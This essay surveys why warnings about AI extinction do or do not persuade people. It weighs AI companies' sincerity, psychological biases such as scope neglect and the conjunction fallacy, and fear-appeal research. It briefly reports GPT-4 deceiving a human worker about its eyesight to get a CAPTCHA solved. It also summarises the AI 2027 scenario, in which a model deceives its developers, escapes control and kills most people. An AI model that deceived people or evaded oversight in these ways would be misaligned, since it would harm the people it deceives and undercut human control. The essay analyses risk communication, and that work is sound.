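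Other critics see the warnings as advertising. OpenAI released GPT-4 with a "system card", a report on the model's tests and failures. It described how GPT-4 had claimed to have poor eyesight to get a human worker to solve an online puzzle meant to keep robots out. Quanta Magazine's *Why do we tell ourselves scary stories about AI* (2026) points out that the card left out the prompts and help that people had given the model, and calls such stories "the best advertising money can't buy". The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Dear AI Companies*, calls the habit "doom trolling" and asks the companies to explain the benefits and costs of their tools like any other business.

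Hammer thinks the same warnings are terrible advertising, and suggests that Harvard Business School teach them as an example of how not to sell a product. Both views could be right if the warnings impress investors but put off voters. According to Information for Practice's *Why AI companies want you to be afraid of them*, the companies say they are only warning people about an inevitable future. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes Anthropic employees who spend their evenings and weekends discussing whether AI will cure cancer or destroy humanity, which suggests that their concern is more than marketing.

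*Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) proposes a test for the executives who signed the Center for AI Safety's statement. If they think that current systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, they should shut down their data centres. None of them did. But a person can sincerely fear a technology, expect a rival to build it anyway, and decide that it would be safer in their own hands. That belief is also very convenient for an ambitious person, so we can learn little about the executives' sincerity from the fact that they kept building.

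Better evidence would be behavior much more likely from a sincere executive than from a cynical one, or the reverse. Private messages are one place to look, since tobacco companies' internal papers eventually showed that their executives knew more than they admitted. In May 2015, before OpenAI existed, Sam Altman wrote to Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. He thought the answer was almost certainly no, and that it would be good if someone other than Google got there first. The email, which came out years later in a lawsuit, suggests that his worry was real and that his ambition was also there from the beginning.

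Swoboda and colleagues note that in 2024 whistleblowers complained to American regulators that OpenAI had used restrictive agreements to stop employees from reporting safety risks. A company that wanted the public to be afraid would also have no reason to silence frightened staff, so this looks like an ordinary firm hiding bad news, although a firm might want to choose which frightening stories get out.

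The companies' lobbying is more revealing and less flattering. In 2023, while Altman was asking Congress to license powerful AI systems, OpenAI was pressing European officials to lighten the AI Act. In 2024 it opposed the Californian bill on catastrophic risks, which applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. That threshold made it of little use for burdening small competitors, and a company terrified of extinction should have welcomed the bill. OpenAI said it preferred federal rules, but none existed. Other company heads behaved differently. Musk supported the bill, and Anthropic said after amendments that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. But Musk's record is mixed, since he had set up a new AI company, xAI, about two weeks before the pause letter he signed.

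The most convincing evidence that a company believes its own extinction warnings would be a decision to give up a large amount of money while its rivals carried on, before any accident forced it to act. A pause after an accident is harder to interpret, because a company that cared nothing about extinction would still want to avoid lawsuits. A company gives up less by making a statement. In June 2026 Anthropic said that it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing frontier development. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute published a response that treats such announcements as only a way to manufacture trust. It is fair to be suspicious of statements that require little sacrifice, but if building AI and offering to pause it both count as public relations, no behaviour could contradict the theory.

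Executives' motives don't settle how dangerous AI is, because the argument for the risk doesn't depend on the executives. Their motives matter more to how listeners respond. Conservatives in Engagious's first focus groups were unmoved by warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei. In remarks that Willison (2026) reproduces, Amodei doubts that a glossy campaign would win back the public's trust and says that "actually curing cancer" would. Campaigners can't wait for that, but they can quote people who have less to gain, such as Hinton, who left Google in 2023 to criticise the industry freely.

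## Whether people can weigh extinction when they are told of it

Even from a trustworthy speaker, a warning about extinction can work only if listeners can judge how bad extinction would be and how likely it is. Psychologists have tested this directly in a few studies, but many of the claims campaigners repeat about it come from experiments that asked people about birds, number series or lists of adjectives.

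### Parfit's three outcomes

In his 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everybody. According to the EA Forum's *Derek Parfit*, everyone agrees that each outcome is worse than the one before, but Parfit expected most people to see the greater difference between peace and the first war. He thought the difference between the two wars was greater, because survivors of the first could rebuild and have descendants for a very long time, and extinction would prevent that.

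In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) put a version of this question to 1,251 Britons, 855 Americans and 196 Oxford students. They replaced nuclear war with an unspecified catastrophe, and lowered the death toll in the middle outcome to 80% so that recovery would seem more plausible. Participants first ranked the three outcomes. Those who ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst then said whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and 80% dying, or between 80% and 100% dying. Schubert and colleagues counted those who chose the second difference as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

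Other participants read altered versions. In one, the victims were zebras, and in another, people became sterile instead of dying. A third included a reminder to consider the long-term consequences and a note that humanity could recover from a partial catastrophe but would have no future after extinction. In the last, people would eventually live for a very long time without war, crime or sadness, unless humanity died out. The table shows how many participants found extinction uniquely bad.

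| Version | British public | American public | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| People die, no reminder | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| Zebras die | 44% | 35% | – |
| People become sterile | 47% | 29% | – |
| People die, with a reminder of the long-term future | 50% | 39% | – |
| People die, with a wonderful future otherwise | 77% | 67% | 77% |

The answers to the basic version make sense if people were counting deaths. In a world of 8 billion, the first catastrophe kills 6.4 billion people and extinction kills another 1.6 billion, so the first difference is four times as large. With Parfit's original 99%, it would be 99 times as large. People also chose the second difference more often when the victims were zebras, or when people were sterilised instead of killed, though the sterilisation result was not statistically significant in the American sample.

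The reminder about the future was only a few sentences long, but it roughly doubled the share of people who found extinction uniquely bad. However, it also came close to giving people the answer. It affected who was included in the comparison too, because people who did not give the expected ranking were left out, and they made up 22% of the Britons who read the reminder, against 17% in the basic version. Counting everyone, the British share still rose from 19% to 39%.

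Schubert and colleagues also recruited 71 people who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause. Of those who read the basic version and gave the expected ranking, 24 out of 28 found extinction uniquely bad without any reminder. The people most likely to write warnings about extinction therefore already hold a view that about four in five members of the public don't share.

The public is not obviously wrong. In *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition*, a reply to the philosopher Jeff McMahan, Roberts (2025) argues that a world in which she has a third child is, other things equal, neither better nor worse than one in which she doesn't. Someone who agrees may not count it as a loss if billions of future people never exist. Ordinary Americans also seem close to neutral. When Schubert and colleagues asked 183 of them whether the world gets better if a happy person comes into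 existence, the average answer was 4.45 on a seven-point scale, just above the midpoint. Shulman and Thornley left future generations out of their calculation partly because many voters hold views like this.

### Scope neglect

Anyone who judged extinction by the number of deaths would still think it extremely bad. But people often respond very little to numbers, a tendency psychologists call scope neglect. In the best-known experiment, reported in *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues, 1992), separate groups said how much they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 migrating birds. *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* (Yudkowsky, 2008) gives the average answers as $80, $78 and $88, so people would pay only 10% more to save a hundred times as many birds. The usual explanation is that people picture one exhausted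 bird soaked in oil and put a price on how the picture makes them feel.

Exxon paid for the research after the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, when it expected to face damage claims based on such surveys. The company had an interest in evidence that these surveys were unreliable, although a member of the team writes that Exxon did not influence the work. Critics also note that the questionnaire described even 200,000 birds as only about 2% of the population, so people may reasonably have thought all three losses were small.

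People respond more to numbers when human lives are at stake, but still much less than proportionally. In a study that Yudkowsky cites, a 600-fold increase in the risk from drinking water roughly quadrupled what people would pay to remove it, from $3.78 to $15.23.

Paul Slovic, the psychologist who worked on the nanotechnology experiments, argues that compassion can even fall as the number of victims rises. In a 2014 paper, "Compassion Fade", he and colleagues reported that people's compassion and generosity were greatest towards a single child in need and declined as soon as there were two. Lemeshko connects this numbing with the Australian bushfires of 2019–20, after which donations surged and then dropped within months. But a decline over time may have other causes, such as reduced news coverage.

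One of Slovic's most famous results is also in doubt. In 2007 he and two colleagues reported that people gave more to a named girl in Mali than to a charity that described hunger in statistics, but a larger replication published in 2023 found no such difference. All of this research concerned strangers or animals. A warning about extinction also concerns the listener and everyone they love, and nobody has shown that people care less about their own children when other people's children are in danger too.

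### Does understanding the scale change priorities?

Scope neglect in fundraising has a simple remedy. Karlsson, Hellström and colleagues, in *Unit Asking*, found that people gave more if they first said what they would give to help one child, animal or other unit, and then what they would give to help many. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) adapted this remedy to extinction in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*.

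In a January 2023 survey, 1,000 Americans said how likely extinction would have to be this century before preventing it became the highest priority of governments and society. Half had first answered the same question about the death of everybody in a city of one million. Their median threshold for extinction was 9.5%, compared with 20% for the others. Thinking about the smaller disaster first lowered the threshold, but by much less than counting lives would suggest. The world has about 8,000 times as many people as the city, so somebody who set a threshold of 40% for the city and gave every life equal weight would set one of 0.005% for the world.

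The lower threshold also made no detectable difference to priorities. Participants compared reducing extinction risk with healthcare, education and three other issues on a scale from −3 to +3, where positive numbers favoured reducing extinction risk. The averages were 0.64 for those who had considered the city and 0.54 for the rest.

Coleman and colleagues then gave another group 10 to 15 minutes of training in expected value, multiplying how bad an outcome would be by how likely it is. Most participants learned the method, but their priorities were almost identical to those of people without the training (−0.69 and −0.68). The trained participants also put the chance of extinction this century much lower, at a median of 5% instead of 12%. These results should discourage advocates who hope to win people over with the arithmetic.

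Coleman and colleagues' own averages give some reason to doubt their suggestion that people's priorities may be relatively fixed. Without any intervention, Americans leaned towards prioritising extinction by 0.54 points in the first experiment and away from it by 0.68 in the second, two months later. Those in the first had just read about a risk that would kill everyone in the world, which may have affected their answers. The two experiments had different participants, but priorities that vary this much between surveys don't look fixed.

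People's answers also depend heavily on the question. In a survey of 185 Americans in 2022, 63% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be society's "very highest priority". But 71% estimated the risk to be lower than the level at which they said reducing it should become the highest priority, so at least a third of the sample must have done both. In 2024 another 251 Americans ranked eight issues, and extinction came sixth, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness and law and order, but ahead of transport and car crashes. People disagreed more about where to put extinction than about any other issue.

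In these surveys, about 7% of Americans said extinction within a century would be good, and roughly a quarter said it would be neither good nor bad. Yudkowsky suspects that the topic of extinction triggers a different way of thinking, in which people who would never hurt a child wonder aloud whether humanity deserves to survive.

All of this fieldwork took place between 2022 and early 2024, so it can't show how the public would rank extinction in 2026. Coleman and colleagues also asked about extinction in general, and people might answer differently about AI alone.

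### Missing examples and borrowed ones

Yudkowsky wrote his chapter mainly for people who estimate risks, but the errors he describes could affect anyone who hears a warning. One comes from availability, the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. In one study, people thought accidents and disease caused equal numbers of deaths, when disease killed about 16 times as many people. A follow-up found that such errors closely matched newspaper coverage. People who live on flood plains likewise tend to treat the worst flood they remember as the worst possible. Nobody can remember a human extinction, so Yudkowsky expects people to underestimate the risk.

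The surveys only partly support this. In Coleman's first surveys, the median estimate of the chance of extinction this century was 5% in the United States and 15% in China. An earlier survey of 80 specialists found a median of 6%. But in an older study that asked when humanity would die out, only about 3% of people gave a date within 100 years. People may not have a settled estimate of the risk that availability could distort.

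When there are no real examples, people may use one from fiction. Yudkowsky complains that journalists writing about AI mention the *Terminator* films as if they were a historical case. He links this to anchoring, in which an irrelevant number pulls people's estimates towards it. In one experiment, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at 15 or 65 and then estimated what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median estimate was 25% among those who saw 15 and 45% among those who saw 65. Someone who knows that a film is fiction might still start from it and adjust too little.

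Films could make a warning about extinction more or less convincing. A viewer who expects armed robots may see none and conclude that there is nothing to worry about. Yudkowsky cites no experiment that measured how films affect people's estimates of the risk of extinction, so the idea that films affect these estimates is a reasonable extension of research on other subjects.

### The conjunction fallacy and *AI 2027*

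Detail can also make a disaster seem likelier than it is. In an experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, 88 students read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cared about discrimination. Of these, 89% thought she was more likely to be a bank teller active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. This is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. For any two events,

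*P*(A and B) = *P*(A) × *P*(B given A) ≤ *P*(A).

Professional forecasters have made the same mistake. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group gave significantly higher figures for the chance that this would happen and that Russia would also invade Poland, since an invasion would be a reason for the break.

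*AI 2027*, the scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, tells a much longer story. In outline, an American company automates its own AI research, and China steals one of its models. The company presses on despite signs that its newest system is deceiving it. In the worse of the two endings, AI escapes human control and kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. Suppose a reader gives each of those five steps a 70% chance, provided the earlier ones have happened. The numbers are invented, but the chance of the whole story is then

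0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.17.

So a reader who finds every step likely should still think the whole story unlikely. The story may feel more likely than 17% because the steps explain one another. The theft gives the company a reason to hurry, and the hurry explains why it ignores the warning signs. The bare claim that AI will kill nearly everyone must be at least as probable as the story, since it would also be true if AI did so without China stealing anything, but it may sound far-fetched without those explanations.

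Yudkowsky notes that people tend to underestimate the combined chance of many separate possibilities, and that extinction is a risk of this type. Suppose there are ten separate ways for AI to cause extinction, each with a 2% chance, and only one of them can happen. The total risk is 20%, although any one story is 98% likely to be false. If a critic shows that one of the ten is impossible, the estimate falls only to 18%.

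This does not make *AI 2027* a mistake, because reading about one possible route to extinction can reasonably make people take the general risk more seriously. The fallacy is only in thinking the detailed story more likely than the general claim. But the date in the title adds another condition, and if 2027 passes quietly, many readers may think the whole warning was wrong.

Rewording a question can reduce this mistake. In one of Tversky and Kahneman's problems, the share of people who made it fell from 65% to 25% when the question asked how many out of 100 people fitted each description instead of what percentage. An advocate could similarly ask readers to imagine 100 possible futures and count how many follow the story. No experiment seems to have measured how *AI 2027* affects its readers' estimates.

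### The three barriers that Seismic's authors name

Trippenbach and colleagues give three psychological reasons why extinction warnings have not mobilised people, and suggest that much of the population may be "constitutionally incapable" of engaging with such warnings. All three reasons rest on established lines of research that vary a good deal in strength.

The first barrier is that people avoid thinking about death. According to terror management theory, they protect themselves from the fear of dying by clinging to their self-esteem and their culture's values. In a typical experiment, some participants write about their own death while others write about something like dental pain. They all then do an apparently unrelated task, such as rating an essay that criticises their country. In a 1989 study cited by Trippenbach and colleagues, American judges who had written about death set an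 average bail of $455 for a woman accused of prostitution, compared with $50 for other judges.

A 2010 review of 277 experiments found a fairly large average effect, but journals' tendency to publish positive results may have inflated it. In a later project, Many Labs 4, 17 laboratories repeated a classic experiment with 1,550 people and found no effect, whether or not the original researchers had advised them. Defenders of the theory replied that many of the laboratories had recruited fewer people than planned, and that the effect appeared in those that had followed the plan. The dispute is unsettled, so the theory is a weak basis for advice to campaigners.

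Even if the effect is real, these experiments mostly measured harsher judgements and greater loyalty to one's own side, which is different from ignoring a warning. Participants also thought about their own death in a world that would carry on. According to the theory, people take comfort from the children, nation or work that will outlive them. Extinction would remove these too, so it might provoke a stronger reaction or a different one. (Research on frightening messages is a separate matter.)

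The evidence for the second barrier, exponential growth bias, is much better. In a 1975 study by Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria, people saw number series such as 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 and estimated how each would continue. Five steps later, that series reaches about 22,000. It was not unusual for two-thirds of participants to give less than a tenth of the right answer, and explaining exponential growth to them did not help. Researchers have since found the same error in people's estimates of savings, debts and epidemics.

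Trippenbach and colleagues argue that *AI 2027* feels unrealistic because the public can't picture AI systems improving themselves at an accelerating rate. The closest evidence comes from experiments in early 2020, in which Americans underestimated how fast COVID-19 would spread, and those whose error the researchers corrected became more supportive of social distancing. This suggests that such errors can affect support for a policy and that campaigners can reduce them. But none of the experiments used a message about extinction, and the spread of the virus had already been recorded, whereas rapid AI self-improvement is a forecast that specialists dispute. A reader who rejects *AI 2027* may understand exponential growth but doubt that it will continue.

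The third barrier is that people respond weakly to anything outside their own experience. Trippenbach and colleagues cite the self-reference effect as support. In the original 1977 experiment, people answered questions about adjectives, such as whether a word rhymed with another or whether it described them. They later remembered more of the words they had considered as descriptions of themselves. A 1997 review of more than 100 studies confirmed the effect.

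However, remembering an adjective is very different from believing a warning or acting on it. The effect also depends on whether something concerns you, and a disaster that kills everyone concerns you whether or not it has happened before. Availability better explains why people discount unprecedented events, and the research on floods is more relevant than the research on adjectives. But the flood research still provides little evidence of how people react when somebody describes extinction to them.

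None of the studies that Trippenbach and colleagues cite for these barriers seems to have tested a warning about extinction. Their own message test included one, but the ranking doesn't show why people preferred messages about jobs. Fear of death, trouble understanding growth curves, and disbelief could each have given the extinction warning the same low score.

Researchers have shown that most people think mainly about the immediate deaths when they consider extinction, and that a short reminder leads many more of them to consider the lost future. Both findings hold in Britain and the United States. When people had to choose, they ranked extinction below everyday problems, but nobody has checked whether those who read the reminder would give extinction a higher priority.

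## Whether frightening people makes them stop listening

People who understand how bad extinction would be may still turn away from the subject because it frightens them. Since the 1950s, psychologists have studied fear appeals, which are messages meant to change attitudes or behaviour by describing a threat. They have much more evidence on fear appeals than on how people think about extinction, but most of the fear appeal research concerns topics such as smoking, condoms and tooth-brushing.

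### Where "apocalypse fatigue" came from

In November 2009 Ted Nordhaus and Michael Shellenberger, founders of the Breakthrough Institute, an environmental research group, wrote an essay on American climate opinion for the magazine Yale Environment 360. Its title helped to popularise the term "apocalypse fatigue". The essay, which Common Dreams reprinted as *Apocalypse Fatigue* (2009), begins with Pew polling in which the share of Americans who said the world was warming fell from 71% in April 2008 to 56% in October 2009.

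Nordhaus and Shellenberger put much of the blame on how campaigners talked. Climate change seemed distant and had no obvious enemy, so most people weren't alarmed enough to pay attention. Calls for sacrifice then provoked what psychologists call system justification, a need to see the existing social order as fair. Nordhaus and Shellenberger argued that each louder warning drove away "a conservative or moderate for every liberal" it recruited. People who heard that science required them to change their whole way of life concluded that something was wrong with the science.

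The polls are weak evidence that frightening people makes them stop listening. A recession began between them and may explain some of the decline in belief in warming, though Nordhaus and Shellenberger point out that belief had already slipped from 79% to 71% before the recession. They also report that climate opinion had barely changed in two decades and that most Americans gave the subject little thought, and people can't be tired of a warning they have hardly listened to. Pew's figure was back up to 67% by October 2012, although campaigners had kept issuing warnings.

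People who talk about apocalypse fatigue may be making any of three claims. The first is that a single frightening message leaves people less persuaded than before. In a newspaper article, Nordhaus and Shellenberger wrote that fear-based appeals about climate change "inspire denial, fatalism and polarisation". The second is that repeated warnings wear people out. Science's *Amid Worrisome Signs of Warming, ‘Climate Fatigue’ Sets In* (2009) suggested that a "drumbeat of dire warnings" might be eroding public concern, and Big Think's *Science and Yale Environment 360 on Climate Fatigue* reports a similar worry from the political scientist Roger Pielke. The third is that hopelessness stops people from acting even if they believe the warning. DeSmog's *Nordhaus and Shellenberger* quotes the two men as saying that stories of ecological apocalypse "tend to provoke fatalism".

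If a frightening message makes people stop listening immediately, campaigners should avoid fear. If people stop listening because they hear too many warnings, campaigners should warn them less often, and if they stop because they feel hopeless, campaigners should offer them something to do. These explanations also need different evidence. A ten-minute experiment can test whether one message backfires, but not how people respond after hearing a hundred.

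### Threat first, then efficacy

The most influential account of how fear appeals work is the extended parallel process model, which the communication researcher Kim Witte published in 1992. According to the model, people who hear a warning first judge how severe the harm would be and how likely it is to happen to them. If the threat seems trivial or unlikely, they don't think much about the rest of the message.

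If the threat seems serious, people become afraid and look for a way to protect themselves. They then judge efficacy, which Witte divides into response efficacy (whether the recommended action would work) and self-efficacy (whether they can carry it out). A leaflet on tetanus can raise response efficacy by explaining that a vaccine is the best protection, and self-efficacy by explaining how easy it is to get one.

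People who think they can deal with the threat act to control the danger, for example by getting vaccinated. Those who think they can't will try to control their fear instead, perhaps by avoiding the subject, denying the threat or deciding that somebody is manipulating them. A more frightening message then makes things worse, because it gives them more fear to defend against. If the message doesn't address whether people can deal with the threat, they rely on what they already believe about that.

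In the case of AI, two different leaflets might arrive at a house in Britain. The first says that companies are racing to build superintelligence and that some of the scientists involved think it could kill everyone, including the reader's children. The second says the same, then asks the reader to take five minutes to write to their MP in support of the bill to ban superintelligence.

A reader who finds the idea far-fetched will throw away either leaflet before they get as far as judging efficacy. A reader who believes the warning will want to do something about it. The first leaflet, which has no demand, gives them nothing to do, so they are likely to fall back on the common view that one person can't influence AI companies. Witte's model predicts that they will then try to forget the warning or persuade themselves that the scientists are exaggerating.

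The second leaflet gives the reader a clear action, so self-efficacy is high. Response efficacy is harder to establish, because the letter has to influence the MP and the resulting law has to reduce the danger. ControlAI's British subscribers won an estimated one signature for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails they sent, and a British ban would not bind a company in California. A reader who thought about this might feel just as helpless as a reader of the first leaflet. Unlike a tetanus vaccine, which protects the person who gets it, a letter about AI helps only if many other people also act. Campaigners who ask for the letter therefore also have to explain how a national law could lead to an international one.

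### What experiments on fear appeals found

Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues (2015), in *Appealing to Fear*, combined 127 articles, which gave them 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. In each experiment, one group received a frightening message, and a comparison group received a milder message, a neutral one or none. The researchers measured the difference in attitudes, intentions and behaviour as

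*d* = (average in the fear group − average in the comparison group) / standard deviation.

The average effect size (*d*) was 0.29, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.35. A typical person in the fear group was therefore more persuaded than about 61% of the comparison group. On a 100-point scale of support for a policy, with a standard deviation of 25 points, an effect of this size would be a gain of about seven points.

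Frightening messages that included a statement about efficacy had an average effect of about 0.43, compared with about 0.21 for those that did not. This fits Witte's model, but messages without such a statement still persuaded people, although on the strictest reading of the model they should have backfired. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired on average. Results varied widely between samples, though, and some were negative, so an individual campaign could still do harm.

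Raising the level of fear in a message from moderate to high did not seem to make it more effective. In the 21 samples that allowed this comparison, the difference was −0.05, with a confidence interval from −0.34 to 0.24. Predictions from terror management theory about messages that mention death also failed, although 89 samples included such messages. Fear worked better for actions people had to take only once, such as getting vaccinated, than for those they had to keep up, such as exercising. If this also holds in politics, fear may be better at getting people to sign a petition than at keeping them in a campaign for years.

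Efficacy information seems to help mainly by telling people that the remedy works. *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (Bigsby and Albarracín, 2022) analysed 158 comparisons with 19,736 participants. The average effect was 0.35 when the message said the recommended action would work (response efficacy) and 0.18 when it did not address this. Telling people that they were able to carry out the action (self-efficacy) added nothing. However, only one of the 84 manuscripts varied self-efficacy separately from response efficacy, so this doesn't show that self-efficacy information is useless. The two meta-analyses also share an author and many studies, so the second is only partly independent of the first.

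Some psychologists still object to fear appeals. In 2013 Gjalt-Jorn Peters and two colleagues analysed a much smaller set of experiments that had measured behaviour, and found that fear changed behaviour only when people believed they could act effectively against the threat. This makes it risky to frighten people who feel unable to respond, even if the larger analyses suggest that such messages usually do no harm.

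A more serious limitation for anyone warning about extinction is that these experiments mostly covered dental hygiene, safe driving, HIV, alcohol and drugs, smoking, cancer and other diseases. In Bigsby and Albarracín's collection, 80% of the comparisons were about health. People who follow health advice usually protect themselves without having to persuade a government first. The category closest to existential risk covered the environment and society, with 11 comparisons and 2,228 people. Its average effect was only 0.06, a gain of one and a half points on the same 100-point scale. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no reliable difference between topics, but it would be unwise to expect a warning about AI to work as well as one about cancer.

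### Dire messages about the climate

The best-known experiments supporting the view that frightening messages fail at once are in Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer's *Apocalypse Soon?* (2011). They started from the idea that many people need to believe that people generally get what they deserve. A climate disaster that kills innocent children contradicts that belief, so people may protect it by doubting that the disaster will happen.

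In the first experiment, 97 students at Berkeley read an article about global warming that ended with either catastrophic consequences or possible solutions. The hopeful ending made students less sceptical about warming, while the dire ending made those who believed strongly in a just world more sceptical. In the second experiment, 45 people unscrambled sentences that described the world as either just or unjust, then watched frightening climate advertisements featuring children. Those who had unscrambled the sentences about a just world became more sceptical and less willing to reduce their emissions.

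The explanation is plausible, but the two experiments had only 142 participants in total. The main result also depends on how a message interacts with a person's beliefs, which is hard to measure reliably in groups this small. Other researchers have had trouble repeating many findings that rely on sentence-unscrambling tasks. No large direct replication seems to have settled whether the effect is real.

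Willer later joined a much larger project, *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024), which tested 11 ways of encouraging climate action on 59,440 people in 63 countries. One group read a frightening "doom and gloom" message about the consequences of climate change, while a control group read a passage from a literary text. The project did not measure belief in a just world.

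None of the 11 approaches lowered average belief in climate change, so the frightening message did not cause the general rise in scepticism that Nordhaus and Shellenberger feared. Belief already averaged about 86 on a 100-point scale, which left little room for it to rise.

The frightening message increased people's willingness to share climate information on social media by 12.1%, more than any other message. It also increased willingness among people who mostly did not believe in climate change. Support for climate policies did not fall on average, but it fell among people whose initial belief in climate change was low to moderate. The researchers estimated these initial beliefs statistically, so the evidence of a backlash is weaker than the evidence on average effects.

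In the last test, participants could plant up to eight real trees, but they had to work through pages of a dull task, searching for numbers with an even first digit and an odd second digit. People who had read the frightening message completed fewer pages than the control group. A campaigner who judged the message by how widely people shared it would have missed this difference.

Vlasceanu and colleagues consider whether the frightening message reduced tree-planting by making people feel helpless, but writing a letter to a child in the future, which increased policy support the most, also reduced it. The approaches that reduced tree-planting were also the ones that took longest, so participants may have run out of time or patience, though some of the negative effects remained after the researchers adjusted for this. Tree-planting is also a private good deed, and someone could reasonably stop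 doing it because they had decided that only governments could solve the problem.

### Fear and hope in articles about AI

A master's student at Oxford, who posted her results on the Effective Altruism Forum as Johanna, tested the effect of emotional tone in messages about AI. She randomly divided 1,200 Americans into four groups. Three groups each read a different version of an article explaining that advanced AI might cause a catastrophe through misuse or by escaping human control. One version covered only the dangers, another emphasised promising efforts to reduce them, and the third moved from fear to hope. The fourth group was a control.

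The frightening article raised perceived risk the most, followed by the mixed version and then the hopeful one. On a seven-point scale, 9% of people who read the frightening article rated the existential risk from AI as extremely high, compared with 2% of the control group. The share who rated it extremely low was a third of the control group's. Frightening readers did not make them shut out the message, although they found this article less credible than the others.

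All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI. Average support was highest after the hopeful article, but the differences between the three were not statistically significant. An automatic summary posted under Johanna's results omits this and says that a hopeful appeal "creates greater support for AI regulation". Her own analysis suggests that feeling hopeful did not cause the higher average. People who felt more fear were more likely to support regulation. The hopeful article seems to have done better because readers found it more credible and thought regulation would be more effective, which fits the findings on response efficacy.

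The frightening article increased support most for a proposed six-month pause in AI development. People who felt more hopeful were less likely to support the pause, perhaps because they thought others already had the problem under control. A campaigner who wants a drastic measure might therefore lose support by being too reassuring. The frightening and hopeful articles both made people somewhat more likely to say they would read or talk about AI's risks in the next six months, but nobody checked whether they did.

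Johanna completed the study in one summer for a degree in sustainability. She warns that she tested too many things without strong hypotheses and had difficulty choosing statistical methods. She used only one article for each tone, so some other difference in the writing could also explain the results. Participants reported their emotions after reading, and those who felt afraid may already have been more willing to support regulation. Still, the study is one of the few experiments to vary the tone of a message about extinction from AI, and its results show no sign that fear fails immediately.

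Together with the larger studies, this suggests that frightening messages don't generally fail immediately. They usually persuade people a little, and one about AI can raise both perceived risk and support for action. The main exception is people who already doubt the danger, though the evidence for this exception comes from an experiment on climate change, an issue on which Americans had taken sides long before.

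### Does hopelessness stop people from acting?

At least a weak form of the claim about hopelessness has better support. In 19 comparisons with 2,166 participants, Bigsby and Albarracín compared frightening messages that encouraged people about the remedy with frightening messages that didn't mention it or cast doubt on it. Encouragement had an average effect of about 0.8, well over twice the usual effect of a fear appeal. A believable remedy therefore seems to matter more than extra fear.

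The stronger claim, that people do nothing when they see little hope, is doubtful. In Bigsby and Albarracín's main analysis, even messages that cast doubt on the remedy had a positive effect of 0.23 compared with milder messages or none. The reaction to *The Day After* also goes against Witte's model. Viewers felt less able to prevent nuclear war afterwards but more inclined to try, though few seem to have followed through.

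Another way to test the claim is to study people who already expect the world to end. The psychologist Matthew Billet and three colleagues surveyed 1,409 American adults, including Catholics, mainline and evangelical Protestants, Jews, Muslims and nonreligious people. They asked how soon the end would come, whether humans or a divine force would cause it, how much personal influence people had over it, and whether it would be good or bad.

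Nearly a third of participants believed the world would end within their lifetime, according to UBC Psychology's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe*. If that belief made people give up, those who held it should have been less interested in preventing disasters. Billet and his colleagues randomly assigned each person to consider one of five kinds of global risk: economic, environmental, geopolitical, societal or technological (including unregulated AI). They asked how severe the risk was and whether people would support extreme measures against it, such as spending a huge share of the national budget on it or imposing martial law.

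In *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans*, Petrova (2026) reports that people who thought the end was near considered the risks more severe and were more willing to support extreme measures. People who thought a divine force would cause the end were less willing to support such measures, while people who thought humans would cause it saw greater risk. According to the university's account, people who thought the end was both near and caused by humans also supported more extreme action, but Petrova links belief in human causes only to perceived risk.

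This suggests that people can expect the end of the world and still want to prevent it, especially if they think humans are responsible. Campaigners may therefore weaken their case if they describe superintelligence as inevitable rather than as something that particular companies could stop building. They may also struggle to persuade people who believe God has already decided how the world will end, though these people could still want to prevent a disaster that wouldn't end it.

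The survey can't show that beliefs about the end of the world caused people's answers. Billet and his colleagues controlled for conservatism, neuroticism, religious fundamentalism and conspiratorial thinking, but some other difference between people could explain the results. Respondents were divided among five kinds of risk, so only about 280 considered technology. It is also puzzling that people who thought the end would be good were more tolerant of the risks but also more supportive of extreme action. Support for martial law is a strange measure of readiness to prevent a disaster, because someone could want the government to take over because they feel powerless themselves.

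Hopelessness therefore probably weakens a warning without making it useless. It may deter people from volunteering or organising more than from supporting a law, since supporters only need to believe that the government could act. Neither the fear-appeal experiments nor Billet's survey tested this in a political campaign.

### Does repetition wear people out?

The claim that frightening people makes them stop listening, which the word "fatigue" describes, has the least evidence for or against it. Shellenberger and Nordhaus's *The Long Death of Environmentalism* argues that Al Gore's 2006 film *An Inconvenient Truth* backfired, on the grounds that more Americans thought the news exaggerated global warming after it came out. Gallup's figure rose from 30% in March 2006 to 35% in March 2008. But there was no comparison group of people who hadn't been exposed to the film or its publicity, and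 a five-point rise over two years could have had many causes.

Tannenbaum and colleagues' comparison of fear levels included a 1977 study of dieting that separated single from repeated exposure. People who heard the message once followed its advice better when it was very frightening than when it was moderately frightening (*d* = 0.58). Among people who heard it several times, the moderate version worked better (*d* = −0.43). We would expect this pattern if strong fear wears out, but the comparisons involved only 78 people, and neither difference would be statistically significant alone. The result justifies a larger study, but it is too weak to support advice to campaigners.

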